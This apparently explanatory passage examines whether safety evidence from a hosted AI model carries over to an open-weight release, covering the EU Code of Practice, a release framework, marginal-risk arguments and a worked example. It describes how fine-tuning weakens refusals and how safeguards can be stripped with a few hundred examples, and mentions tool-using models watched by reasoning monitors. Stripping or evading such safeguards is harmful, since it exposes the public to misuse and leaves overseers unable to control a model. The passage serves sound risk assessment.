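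Testing an open model's safeguards is useful even if attackers will remove them, because many operators will leave them in place, and tests of the unaltered model can help protect those operators from accidents. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to the common objection that such testing is pointless, which is that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. That is true, but a closed model's host has a chance to notice those people and cut them off.

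### The EU rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lets developers reuse an earlier model's safety evidence. Under the Code, finalized in July 2025, a developer can do less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In particular, the developer need not bring in independent evaluators. It has to make the case for similar safety separately for each major risk, such as help with biological weapons.

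The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences.
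3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or *affordances* that is likely to raise the risk. Affordances are what a model's surroundings let it do, such as use tools.

A hosted model is a poor reference for its own open release. The two would get the same test scores because their weights are identical, but on a plain reading, the published copy would fail the other two conditions. Publication lets people retrain the model, which is a new route to harm, and removes the provider's filters. The Code also lists a model's release and distribution strategy among the sources of risk.

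The rule works better between two open releases. A developer could rely on an earlier open-weight model's safety assessment if the new model is no more capable and no easier to alter. Test scores help check whether it is more capable. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, so Z.ai could not have reused the older model's cybersecurity assessment under this rule.

The Code expects developers to keep monitoring for risks after release, but it acknowledges that this is hard with open weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), it instead encourages those developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. That advice is sensible, but weaker monitoring makes an open-weight model a less reliable reference for the next one, since its record may look clean only because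 nobody was in a position to see the harm.

According to Tse and colleagues, a company that alters a published model becomes its legal provider, and can acquire duties of its own, if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could lead a software firm to repeat the safety tests, but it will have little effect on someone who anonymously uploads an unrestricted copy.

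Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026) note in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that the legal duties behind the Code have applied since August 2025. The Act allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. Tse and colleagues still treated the Code as current in November 2026. A developer that has not signed the Code must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

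### A framework written for open weights

In their framework, Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, tell developers to retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or release mode, instead of relying on earlier assessments. Moving from an API to open weights changes the release mode, so it calls for new tests even if the model itself hasn't changed.

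The framework also sets a lower bar for what counts as dangerous, because a published model has no filters or account checks to reduce the risk. The appropriate limit depends on how well society can defend itself, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable in three years.

Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the models that others could make from the weights. Under their framework, a developer should publish the weights in full only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and its likely altered versions. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer should stage the release or restrict access. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release.

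These rules are stricter than most current practice, and a company that publishes open weights helped write them. But they don't specify how much lower the limits should be, and they leave the final decision to a "holistic judgment", so two developers could follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The framework also leaves out the risk of losing control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. Open release may not make such failures start more often, but a host has a much better chance of stopping them.

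Developers who retest after a change can still use some of what they learned before it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, sensibly argues that earlier safety claims do not all lapse at deployment, but "none of them is self-renewing". Somebody has to check whether the conditions behind each claim still hold.

### What a release adds to the risk

Others object that such rules may demand too much. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argue for judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models, search engines or textbooks. If a chatbot only repeats what is in any library, publishing its weights adds little danger, even if it never refuses a question. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus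 that marginal risk was the right standard.

Agreement on the standard has not settled the question. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

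The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A company that released the weights of a leading hosted model might therefore give attackers a head start of about four months. The estimate covers general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

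Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who has to wait if a developer keeps its weights private. A government agency or criminal group may be able to steal a similar model or buy access through an intermediary, while a small team of software maintainers may have no such options. In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. If the released model is worth q to a group, releasing it now raises that group's expected capability after t years by

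q × e^(−λt)

The exponential is the probability that the group would still be without a substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of the sophisticated attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, defenders gain more from its release. But opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, gain almost its full value.

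Commey finds that hosting, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards and open weights with minimal restrictions are each the best option under some assumptions, but does not conclude that developers should publish. The results depend heavily on quantities that nobody has measured well, including the amount of opportunistic misuse.

These arguments are about how much evidence a release needs, and they don't make evidence from hosting any more likely to transfer. If three equally capable models are already available to download, a developer could reasonably skip an expensive uplift trial. But it would still have to know that its model is no more capable than those three once someone removes the safeguards, and a year of filtered conversations can't establish that. Evidence from hosting does belong in the comparison as a measure of what attackers can already get from hosted services.

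### A release argument for an imagined model

Suppose a company has hosted a chatbot for a year and wants to publish its weights. Because it updated the model three times in that year, it first sets aside results that apply only to older versions, then sorts the rest.

| Evidence from hosting | What the company can do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of general skill, run without filters | Reuse as a minimum | Skill depends mostly on the weights, and operators may improve on it |
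| Error rates for each type of ordinary request | Reuse with new shares | They hold for operators who keep the model and its instructions unchanged |
| Refusal rates | Rerun | Operators can drop the company's instructions, compress the model or retrain it |
| Tests of dangerous skills | Rerun on altered copies | Refusals and filters may have hidden what the model can do |
| Tests of the model using tools while a monitor reads its reasoning | Rerun without the monitor | Operators may not run one |
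| Count of misuse | No substitute | Users of private copies will be different people, and nobody can count them |
| Record of withdrawing faulty updates | No substitute | The company cannot recall downloaded copies |

Some of the reusable evidence is valuable because it gives a new operator a useful first estimate of its error rate. Reviewers who graded a random sample of conversations found that the model gave a wrong dose in answer to one in 2,000 medication questions. These questions make up 0.5% of hosted requests, so the service makes 2.5 such errors per million requests. A hospital where medication questions make up 40% of requests should expect about 200 per million. The hospital's questions may be harder than the public's, so it should check this estimate against a sample of its own conversations.

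The hosted model refuses 98% of hostile requests. When the company retrains a copy on 1,000 harmless customer-service conversations, as a business might, the copy refuses only 88%, so it answers six times as many hostile requests as the hosted model. The company can warn operators about this and give them the test to repeat after their own changes.

The company next removes the model's refusals on purpose. Toh and Jain report that this can take just a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars. If the company has trained the model to resist such changes, it should ask outsiders to attack that protection. Casper and colleagues know of no method that has withstood more than several hundred steps of hostile retraining by independent testers, although the methods' designers often report much better results.

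The company cannot determine by experiment how much hostile use to expect. Suppose half of all hostile requests to unprotected copies cause harm. If hostile requests make up 0.1% of use, they will cause 500 harms per million requests, and if they make up 5%, they will cause 25,000. The company can publish this range and explain its assumptions, but the hosted misuse count is not a good reason to choose the lower end.

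The last step is to compare the altered copy with the best available open-weight model, altered in the same way and given the same tools. In biology, the copy scores 61% on a test of laboratory problem-solving and the open-weight model scores 60%. In cybersecurity, the copy completes 18 of 40 simulated attacks and the open-weight model completes 6. The company can argue that publishing the weights would add little to the biological risk, at least as far as that test can measure it, but it cannot argue the same for cyber attacks. The hosted record did not show this difference because the filters blocked nearly all dangerous requests in both fields. The company could keep hosting the model, give software maintainers early access so they can fix flaws, and repeat the comparison when a stronger open-weight model appears.
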